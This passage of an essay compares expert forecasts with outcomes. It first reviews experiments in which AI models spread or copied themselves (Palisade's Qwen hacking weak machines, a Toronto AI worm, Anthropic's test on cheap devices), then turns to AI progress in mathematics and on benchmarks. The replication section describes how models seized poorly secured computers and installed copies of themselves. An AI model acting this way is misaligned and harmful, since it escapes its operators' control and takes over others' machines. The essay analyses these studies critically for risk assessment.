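His judgement is qualified by the word "currently", and both the models and the hardware are changing. It also concerns spreading across ordinary networks, whereas a model inside its developer's own data centre would have suitable hardware all around it. And a large model might not need to copy itself at full size, since Air and colleagues suggest that it could set up a smaller model to carry on in its place. People could reasonably disagree about whether to call that self-replication, but it would create much the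 same problem for anyone trying to shut the system down.

Palisade told its models to spread, so its result does not show whether models would replicate without being told to. The evidence on that is mixed. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes tests in which models managed a cluster of computers and had goals such as balancing the workload or keeping a service going. According to Air and colleagues, more than half of the models tried to copy themselves under the pressure of such goals. But starting more copies is an ordinary way to handle a heavy workload, so these attempts need not reflect a drive to survive. Air and colleagues add that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, even though its measure of the models' ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

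### Smaller models, cheaper machines

Even if large models are too big to spread, smaller ones might not be. In June 2026 a team led from the University of Toronto tested a worm that ran on an open model small enough for a single GPU (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). They released it in an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and household devices, and left it alone for seven days in each of 15 runs. On average it spread to 20.4 machines, and its longest line of descent had seven generations.

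The researchers had given the machines common security flaws, and they had built software around the model that fed it information it lacked. Only machines with a GPU received a copy of the model. The others ran the rest of the worm and sent queries to a machine that had a copy. So the worm copied itself much more widely than the AI model did. David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not directly involved, told Scientific American that the work was a "wake-up call" to develop defences.

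Guan and colleagues write that earlier studies, including RepliBench, had dismissed such small models as lacking the necessary abilities. This overstates how firm the earlier judgement was. In RepliBench, Black and colleagues had said that the leading models of early 2025 were not yet a credible threat and were improving rapidly. The Toronto result would surprise anyone who thought only the largest models could run a worm, but it does not contradict RepliBench's findings.

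Anthropic then asked whether an AI system could spread without GPUs. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) said that small models might be months away from being able to replicate on devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. The post reported several experiments, each covering a different part of the task.

In one experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get an AI model running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on 8 of 9 types. In another, the researchers themselves split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. This worked, but The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) gives the speed as 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second, or roughly a thousand words an hour. An AI worm running at that speed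 would take a long time to plan anything.

The experiment closest to replication used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. A worm on one of them had to find the others, copy itself over and set up a working AI model on each. The only open model to complete the whole cycle was GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials, but with so few trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

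Zhou and Freeman stated the main limits of their result. They called it an upper bound on success in the real world because the imitation devices required no login. GLM-5.2 was too large for the devices and directed the copying from a separate server, so it must have installed a smaller model on them. Zhou and Freeman also expected a real worm of this kind to be slow, doubling its numbers every few days. Even so, a worm that doubled every three days would grow from one device to about a million in two months if nobody removed any copies.

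### The October critics

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote on X that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and that "even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline." According to Nolan, Kurtzer noted that Anthropic's own software had started the programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the researchers had left the target machines open.

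He was right that there was no hacking, since the devices had no security to break. He was also right that there was no self-replication in the strict sense, because the model that did the planning never copied itself onto the devices. His point about agency is true too, but the experiment measured what models can do when told to, so it could not have shown what they would do unprompted.

The phrase "engineered to succeed" is less fair, because the researchers made entry easy and every smaller open model still failed to complete the cycle. Kurtzer also rejected a stronger claim than Anthropic's post makes, namely that models can replicate without a data centre now. The post's title says that they "may be capable" of this, which can be read that way, but its first sentence says that they may be months away from it.

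The Dispute Index reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from a journalist at The Register, while Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, took the post as a reminder to watch for thresholds. The critics showed that Anthropic's experiment did not provide a second case of a model replicating, but not that AI models cannot replicate. Qwen had already copied itself in May, on better hardware and by getting through weak security protections.

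The table below compares the experiments by what each supplied and what the AI system did for itself.

| Experiment | Resources | Weights | Installing a copy | Keeping it running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 2024 | Supplied | Supplied | Yes | Simple shutdown scenarios |
| Air and colleagues, Qwen | Seized from easy targets | Supplied | Yes | Three steps, then stopped |
| Air and colleagues, Claude and GPT | Seized from easy targets | Another model's | Yes | Not tested |
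| Guan and colleagues | Seized from easy targets | Supplied | Only on machines with GPUs | Seven days in an isolated network |
| Zhou and Freeman | Open devices | A smaller model's | Yes, directed from elsewhere | Short trials in an isolated network |

The progress has been in the third column of results. No model in these experiments stole its own weights from a company guarding them, or kept its copies alive while skilled people tried to remove them.

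### Anthropic's forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman also forecast that, if small models kept improving at their past rate, one would match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026, which they called a rough estimate. When they published the forecast, no model with 30 billion parameters or fewer had completed the full cycle in their tests. The forecast was still unresolved in early December 2026.

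Anthropic's forecast is about its own test, which had eight imitation devices and no locks. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters had already copied itself across three continents in May, before Anthropic made the forecast. That success does not settle the forecast, because Qwen had powerful GPUs and faced one target at a time.

The forecast will be hard to score even after its deadline. Suppose a small model reaches all eight machines in two of five trials, compared with four of five for GLM-5.2. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about half the time, so five trials are too few to show whether the small model has caught up. The forecast is also conditional, so if no small model catches up, the forecast's defenders can say that progress slowed, which the forecast did not rule out.

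Zhou and Freeman gave no date for their more alarming prediction, that small replicators might be possible "soon after" small models caught up. Those replicators would still have to get into devices that require a login and plan their next steps on hardware too small for GLM-5.2.

A few expert forecasts concern breaking into better-secured computers. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, studied worms that people might build with AI's help. They identify the main obstacle as developing what they call elite exploits, which break into widely used software without any action by the user and give the attacker a high level of control. In a small survey that began in 2025, they asked when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop one in three months. The median answer was 2031 among experts and 2029 among superforecasters.

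Anthropic then developed Mythos, which was much better at this kind of work, and Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late. They don't think AI has reached the threshold, partly because nobody had released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, so the forecasts are still unresolved. Each round of the survey had 17 to 21 people, so the medians could easily have been different. If AI reaches the threshold well before 2029, both groups will have underestimated it, as experts did with the written virology test.

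### Who moved the standard?

Each side accuses the other of changing the test. People who take the risk seriously say that sceptics ask for something harder after every success. They say sceptics first wanted a model to copy itself, then to break into a computer as well, and then to get past real defences. Sceptics say that researchers make the test easier until a model passes and then publish the result under a frightening title.

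To prove the first charge, you would need a sceptic who named a standard, saw a model meet it and then named a harder one. The critics quoted here don't fit that description, because they are different people who commented on different experiments, and Watkins accepted that Palisade had shown something new. The harder conditions also predate the results. In 2023, METR's tests already included acquiring resources, and AISI listed defended weights and long-term survival a year before Palisade published. A critic who complained in May 2026 that the targets had no defences was asking for a test that AISI had already called for.

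The charge against researchers is fair in the case of Fudan. METR had been using a more demanding concept of replication for over a year when the Fudan team, having tested mainly one part of that concept, announced that AI had passed the red line. The charge is only partly fair in Palisade's case. Qwen did hack a computer and replicate itself, as claimed, but the figure people repeated, 81%, came from a model that copied something other than itself. Casanova-Mazet, for one, quoted that figure to Live Science as a sign of a new trend.

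The tests have become harder in some ways and easier in others. Palisade's was harder than Fudan's because the model had to break into the machines, and the Toronto team's was harder still because the machines were so varied. Anthropic removed the security barriers but chose much weaker hardware. Because the tests differ in several ways, people who rank them on a single scale will conclude that the standard rose or fell according to what they already expected.

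Two AI companies have changed how they respond when a model passes tests of autonomous replication. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy at first treated this ability as a reason to apply its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards. In 2024 the company made the ability a checkpoint that does not require those safeguards, and in 2026 it removed the checkpoint from the thresholds for that level. OpenAI moved the same ability from a category that could delay a release to one for research only.

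Both companies relaxed these rules while the measured ability was rising quickly, and this timing fits either of two explanations. They may have concluded that success in simple tests is weak evidence of danger, which is close to what the sceptics argue. They may also have wanted to avoid a threshold that their next models were likely to cross.

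## Forecasts of AI in mathematics and on benchmarks

Forecasts about AI in mathematics are much easier to check than Anthropic's forecast about small self-copying models. Experts and superforecasters wrote down probabilities and dates in advance, and a proof that a computer has checked line by line is hard to dispute. Mathematics also needs no laboratory and endangers nobody, so researchers can test a model on the real task instead of a harmless imitation.

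Forecasts of AI in mathematics and on benchmarks matter to the argument about risk because they test whether specialists can predict what AI will soon be able to do, even though proving theorems doesn't make an AI system dangerous.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the predictions with the outcomes for the 38 of the 172 questions that resolved first.

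The biggest surprise came from the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for gifted school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the domain experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI performance on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

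| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The last row shows a much worse error than the others, partly because its numbers are smaller and partly because it was a yes-or-no question. On the benchmarks, forecasters divided their probability among several ranges of scores. If there were five ranges, someone who knew nothing would give each one 20%, so the experts' 21.4% for MATH would be slightly better than ignorance. On a yes-or-no question the same person would give 50%, and the superforecasters gave less than a twentieth of that.

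A forecaster who answers a yes-or-no question with 2.3% is claiming to know a great deal, although 50% isn't a sensible starting point for every such question. Nobody should give even odds to a landing on Mars next year, for example. The superforecasters' 7.2% for MMLU was also poor. They would have done better by spreading their probability evenly across the question's ranges, unless there were at least fourteen.

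### Scoring the olympiad forecasts

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts, measures how far a forecast was from the outcome. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a completely confident wrong one.

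For the olympiad, the superforecasters score (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.955, and the domain experts (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.835. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. If no AI system had reached gold standard, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007. The superforecasters therefore did worse than the experts by about 0.12, and could have done better by less than 0.007. Their lower forecast had the better expected score only if the true chance was below about 5.5%, halfway between the two forecasts.

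The scores of 0.955 and 0.835 make the two groups look almost equally bad. A Bayes factor shows the difference more clearly, since the experts gave the result about 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did.

Adding up the squared errors for every possible answer makes the olympiad and benchmark forecasts comparable. Assuming five ranges, with the rest of the probability spread evenly, the experts' MATH forecast would score 0.77, compared with 0.80 for a forecast that gave every range the same probability. The superforecasters' olympiad forecast scores 1.91 by the same method, compared with 0.50 for equal probabilities.

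A single miss doesn't prove that anyone was badly calibrated, because about one in 43 events with a 2.3% chance should happen. Stronger evidence of poor calibration is that all four AI results surprised forecasters in the same direction. Superforecasters had assigned these results an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. The four errors are not independent, though, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI after 2022 would have got all of them wrong.

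### Where the same people expected too much

The tournament also asked about green technology, where the forecasters expected too much progress rather than too little. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among domain experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

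In all of these cases, the domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, so their errors were smaller for AI but larger for hydrogen and carbon capture. Together, the AI and climate results fit the explanation that people who work on a technology tend to expect more of it. This is simpler than the explanation that the AI results alone might suggest, which is that the experts understood the technology better. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts on their own subjects were almost equally accurate.

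Individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly, which made the rules hard to beat. However, someone following the no-change rule could never have predicted the first olympiad gold.

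The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. Educated members of the public did far worse than the tournament's participants, so knowledge and practice helped. Accuracy on these questions was not clearly related to people's views on long-term risk.

### Forecasts made one year ahead

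Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the answers.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
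| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it seems, because OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% while the survey was still open. The median forecast for software repairs was about seven points too high. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known result was 66.3%, but after a later correction the forecast was nearly 13 points too low.

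The clear failure was on Cybench, the cybersecurity benchmark, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Judging by the few dozen people who gave reasons, some had a general sense that the tasks were hard and did not extrapolate from the trend. Others misjudged what companies would publish rather than what AI could do. They thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks.

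Both surveys had questions that resolved in 2025, but the tournament's participants answered three years ahead, in 2022, before ChatGPT came out at the end of that year. The AI Digest survey's shorter horizon is an obvious reason for its better results. Another possible reason is that it attracted enthusiasts, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But respondents who gave such early dates were no more accurate than the rest, which counts against that explanation.

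The same people's forecasts were less accurate on questions other than benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

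Forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. Epoch AI concludes that they underestimated how much AI helps people without expertise. But the rating is OpenAI's judgement of its own model, and Active Site's laboratory trial found no significant benefit for novices using models from the same year.

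### A Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems and offered $1 million for each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the others. The panel, another project of the Forecasting Research Institute, has 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers.

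The experts disagreed widely around those medians. A quarter of them gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 81%.

Most of the panel's members were experts on AI or its effects, not on mathematics. One mathematician on the panel wrote that current AI could apply known techniques but seemed unable to do creative work of this kind. Other sceptics said the olympiad was a poor guide, because it sets problems that a talented teenager can solve in an afternoon by known methods. Several thought AI would need an entirely new design. One expert quoted the president of the Clay institute, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about any of the problems.

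The optimists' favourite evidence was a remark by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said his company was close to solving a Millennium problem and that people would see the result within a year or 18 months. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Many sceptics ignored the remark or dismissed it as a company's boast.

The remark also persuaded Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who helped run the panel. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he calls it the biggest influence on his forecasts of 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. He also warns himself that problems people find extremely hard might be relatively easy for a machine.

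By spring 2026 there were signs that the panel was also underestimating AI in software. METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with 80% success, where length is the time a human expert would take. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best figure was 1.5 hours when a new survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.

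### Two proofs in the autumn of 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Millennium Prize problem about them asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which contains a proof by one of its unreleased systems that a singularity can form in finite time.

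The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers set the model to work on all six open problems on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of them. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, one of the researchers. As many as 10,000 copies of the model worked at once for about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. The expense doesn't contradict Brown, since people can sensibly spend that much on something they think is unlikely to work. But some of the best-informed people in the world still misjudged this model a week before it succeeded.

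If the press reports were correct, Hassabis named the right problem and missed the date by about two months, though another company solved it first. The panel's answers are better evidence of how experts judge AI, even though his forecast looks better than theirs. Murphy and colleagues collected all of the panel's answers before anyone knew the result, whereas people remember Hassabis's forecast because it came true.

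The proof also started a dispute about credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems with the help of AI tools, including OpenAI's. He said that OpenAI began its effort only after receiving information about their work. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was public. It said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Whoever deserves the credit, AI did at least a substantial part of the work, which is all that was needed to meet the condition in the panel's question.

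On 20 November Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, and many people consider it the most important open problem in mathematics. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages.

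Nobody could have read that in a day, but computers could check it. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, on four grounds:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library.
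- Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that formal statement.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The first and third checks matter because a computer can confirm a flawless proof of the wrong statement. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and found no errors either. He also wrote a guide for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). The Lean code covers the whole argument, but the 265-page draft of the guide still relied on thirteen statements that he had not yet proved in ordinary mathematical terms, so mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true before they understood why.

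### Proved, understood and certified

The panel's forecasts are harder to score than the proofs are to check. Under the resolution rule in Murphy and colleagues, the answer is yes if there are "credible reports by CMI [the Clay Mathematics Institute] that a solution has been found" and the solution came from AI, or from people who say that AI helped them substantially. If people found it with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. If there are no credible reports from the institute, the answer is no.

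The rule includes neither the prize nor a waiting period. But Mayland, like many of the panel's sceptics, took "solved" to mean solved under the prize rules, which require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. He gave only a 2% probability for 2027 because, with the two-year wait, a solution would have had to appear before the end of 2025.

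The Clay Mathematics Institute's statements don't clearly settle which reading applies. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says the problem "has apparently been settled" and calls the prize process "deliberately unhurried". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from 4 December, welcomes the announcement that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "had been found and formally verified", but says that reaching the required human understanding will be arduous. The second statement could well be enough under the plain wording of the panel's rule, but on Mayland's reading neither proof can count before autumn 2028.

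The table shows how much depends on this, using the Brier score for each possible answer.

| Forecast | Probability | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, by 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Mayland, by 2027 | 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| Median expert, by 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mayland, by 2030 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Median expert, by 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Mayland, by 2040 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

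On a strict reading of the 2027 question, Mayland's forecast would be nearly perfect, even though AI had helped to solve two of the problems more than a year before the deadline. Even the 2030 question could resolve as "no", because the institute took more than seven years to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, and a similar delay would last until 2033. OpenAI has also said that it will not claim the prize, so the lack of an award would be weak evidence about whether its system solved the problem.

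The low figures for 2027 and 2030 are therefore poor evidence of what the experts thought AI could do, because some experts were forecasting how long publication and an institute's review would take. The 2040 figure is better evidence, because fifteen years leaves plenty of time for both. The median expert saw a 40% chance that AI would not have made a substantial contribution to any solution by then, and a quarter of the experts put that chance at about 70% or more, but AI made such a contribution within about a year.

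The median expert was still right that it would probably happen by 2040, and was wrong mainly about the timing. The mathematician who thought current AI could not do creative work and the panellists who thought AI needed a new design had made stronger claims. They could correctly reply that the systems of late 2026 differ from those of 2025, but few people in 2025 expected one year to make that much difference.

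### P versus NP

P versus NP, one of the problems that OpenAI's agents tried in September, is still unsolved, so nobody can yet score a forecast about it. The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. A completed sudoku is easy to check, for instance, but a very large one seems to take far longer to solve. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, meaning that some problems are harder to solve than to check, but nobody has proved it.

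Two specialists might both believe that P and NP differ but disagree about how soon anyone will prove it. After the proofs of autumn 2026, an optimist might say that a proof is close, while a pessimist might say that nobody alive today will see one, because no known approach looks promising.

The optimist and the pessimist would both be domain experts looking at the same results. The optimist is extending a trend from other problems to one that may be much harder. The pessimist is reasoning from known approaches, and AI might find a new one. OpenAI's agents failed to settle P versus NP in September, but this supports the pessimist only slightly, because they had also tried and failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved less than twelve weeks later.

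Neither of these imaginary specialists has given a probability, so nobody could calculate a Brier score for them. A proof next year would refute the pessimist, but because "close" has no deadline, no particular year without a proof would refute the optimist.

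## Where the experts were right and wrong, and why

The table below compares the main cases. "Too low" means people expected less than happened, or expected it later, and "too high" means the opposite. The second column shows whether the claim was about physical law, known engineering, a particular actor or a date. Group forecasts are medians, and the individual forecasters had various reasons for their estimates.

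| Judgement | Kind | Reason given | Later result | Error | Did the result test the claim as stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, 1901: flight needs a new metal or force | Engineering | Weight grows faster than wing area | The Wrights flew in 1903 | Too low | Mostly |
| Rutherford, 1933: power from atoms is moonshine | Engineering | Proton beams use more energy than they release | A reactor ran in 1942 | Too low | Only if he meant every method |
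| Fermi, 1939: 10% chance that fission releases spare neutrons | Physical law | Nobody had measured it | Two teams detected them | Too low | Yes |
| Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, 1946: no bomb will ignite the air | Physical law | Energy losses exceed gains | No ignition | None | Only for the bombs exploded so far |
| Drexler, 1990s: assemblers by about 2015 | Date | Rough estimate | Nobody has built one | Too high | Yes |
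| Smalley, 2001: assemblers will never work | Physical law | Fat and sticky fingers | Nobody has built one | Unknown | No |
| Tournament, 2022: at most 8.6% chance of AI olympiad gold by 2025 | Date | Various | Gold standard in July 2025 | Too low | Yes |
| Tournament, 2022: green hydrogen at $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 | Date | Various | $7.50 | Too high | Yes |
| Amodei, 2023: AI could supply all the missing steps for a bioweapon in two to three years | Actor, date | Trend in models' answers | Anthropic could not rule it out in 2025 | Unknown | No |
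| Virology survey, early 2025: AI matches the best team after 2030 | Date | Various | April 2025 | Too low | Yes |
| AISI, April 2025: AI is not yet a credible replication threat but soon could be | Actor | Models failed at some of the necessary steps | An open model copied itself in May 2026 | None | Partly, since the targets were weak |
| Laboratory survey, 2025: 12% of novices succeed without AI, 27% with it | Actor | Various | 6.6% and 5.2% | Too high | Yes, for 2025 models |
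| AI panel, 2025: 20% chance that AI helps to solve a Millennium problem by 2030 | Date | Various | Two proofs in autumn 2026 | Too low | Depends on the reading |

Six of the thirteen judgements were too low and three were too high. These counts do not give an error rate, since several of the older cases are famous only because somebody was wrong.

### Written work and physical work

Since 2022, forecasts of AI on written or automatically checked tasks have mostly been too low, while forecasts of physical results have been too high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports both errors among the same people. One plausible reason is that a company can run a new model on an old test the day the model is ready, whereas a hydrogen plant takes years to build.

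Two experiments with beginners suggest that AI itself helps more with written work than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices worked on eight sets of biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). In Active Site's laboratory trial, which used models of the same generation, the interval for the ratio of completion rates was 0.24 to 2.62. The two intervals don't overlap, but the first is for accuracy on questions and the second is for completion of laboratory work. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), also concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work.

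Few independent cases support the pattern in the forecasts. The errors about the olympiad, the virology test and the Millennium problems may all come from underestimating the general pace of AI. The hydrogen forecasts were not about AI, so the evidence that people expect too much of AI in physical work comes from one trial with nine successes. One organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute, also collected most of these forecasts. Even if we count written AI tasks, the laboratory trial and climate technology as three independent cases, all three would fit the pattern by chance one time in eight if each error were equally likely to go in either direction. The pattern was also found after the results were known, which is easier than predicting it.

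Some cases don't fit this pattern. The one-year forecast for AI on software repairs, which a computer checks automatically, was seven points too high, and the forecasts for FrontierMath and machine-learning research were almost exact. Growing human cells is physical work, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it. The pattern also fails for earlier periods, when Newcomb and Rutherford underestimated physical inventions and Simon and Newell overestimated computers in chess and mathematics.

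### Obstacles of the day

Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed the law about distinguished but elderly scientists, divided mistaken claims of impossibility into two kinds. *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (Clarke, 2017), a reprint of a 1962 chapter, describes a "failure of nerve", in which experts have all the relevant facts but cannot see what they imply. The companion chapter, *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), describes a "failure of imagination", in which experts do not allow for vital facts that are still undiscovered. The purest example is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that we could never know what the stars are made of. Astronomers later found out by splitting starlight with a spectroscope, an instrument Clarke thinks nobody could have imagined in Comte's day.

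Clarke counts Newcomb's article as a failure of nerve, because earlier writers had already published the basic facts of flight. He counts Rutherford's judgement as a failure of imagination, because fission was still unknown. Rutherford's case is less clear than Clarke suggests, since physicists had known about the neutron for a year, and Szilard saw the possibility of a chain reaction without further discoveries.

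In both kinds of failure, the expert treats a current obstacle as permanent, which explains the errors about flight and nuclear power well. AISI avoided this mistake in 2025 by listing the obstacles to replication and adding that AI might soon overcome them.

The laboratory trial and the hydrogen forecasts count against this explanation, since people who gave present obstacles too much weight would have expected too little, and in both cases they expected too much. Clarke knew of an earlier example of the same mistake. In the nineteenth century, Charles Babbage spent much of his fortune on a mechanical computer he had designed, but never finished it. Babbage was right about the principle, but Clarke thought the workshops of the time could not make the parts precisely enough.

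Clarke's scheme is also hard to test, because he sorted his cases after he knew how they had turned out. He claims that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it enough. The absence of a nanofactory could never refute this claim, because someone could always reply that people hadn't wanted one enough.

### Knowing the subject but not the speed of AI

A virologist can know virology thoroughly without knowing how fast AI is improving at it. The virology survey is the best evidence for this explanation, because AI almost immediately reached a score that most respondents had not expected until after 2030.

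The pace of AI progress is easy to underestimate. In November 2024 the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems in FrontierMath. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of a later, revised set in September 2026. The scores are not directly comparable because the problems differ, but the paper reasonably concludes that an older model's score is a poor guide to what a newer one can do. It also cites an estimate that the length of the tasks AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months. At that rate the length grows 64-fold in two years, which is 16 times the growth someone would expect if they assumed it doubled once a year.

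People who know about AI seem to make smaller errors about how fast it advances, but they still make them. In the 2022 tournament, the domain experts gave the AI results more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did. But the Millennium proofs surprised the panel, most of whom were experts on AI or its effects, and the first proof surprised even OpenAI's own researchers.

The laboratory trial is the clearest counterexample. AI had already outscored virologists on the written test when people forecast the trial's result, and the forecasters expected too much of AI. METR notes that companies released four new leading models during the trial, so the speed of AI progress still affects how long the result stays relevant.

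### Misjudging beginners

The virologists expected 30% of novices to complete the core laboratory tasks with only the internet, but 6.6% did. METR says people had disagreed strongly about this baseline before the trial. Hong and colleagues had consulted experts and run pilot tests, but the tasks were still considerably harder for novices than the team had expected.

Skill can cause this mistake, because specialists who don't know what they are noticing can easily forget that a beginner won't notice it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) describe nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses could not say how they knew. Researchers had to question them about particular babies to identify the signs, some of which the medical literature had not yet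 described.

The superforecasters, who had no such laboratory skill to mislead them, predicted 8% for the group without AI, which was nearly right. But they expected AI to double that figure, so laboratory experience can't explain why they overestimated AI's effect. Hong and colleagues mention research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments. That tendency could explain the gain people expected from AI, but not the virologists' prediction of 30%.

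So many beginners succeeded at growing cells that the result challenged the belief that such work needs a mentor. This counts against the idea that specialists always expect too much of beginners. Specialists may instead be unsure what beginners can do, and so overestimate them on some tasks and underestimate them on others.

### Questions with more than one reading

Some forecasts look right or wrong depending on how one reads the question. The clearest case is the Millennium question, which some forecasters took to include the two-year wait for the prize.

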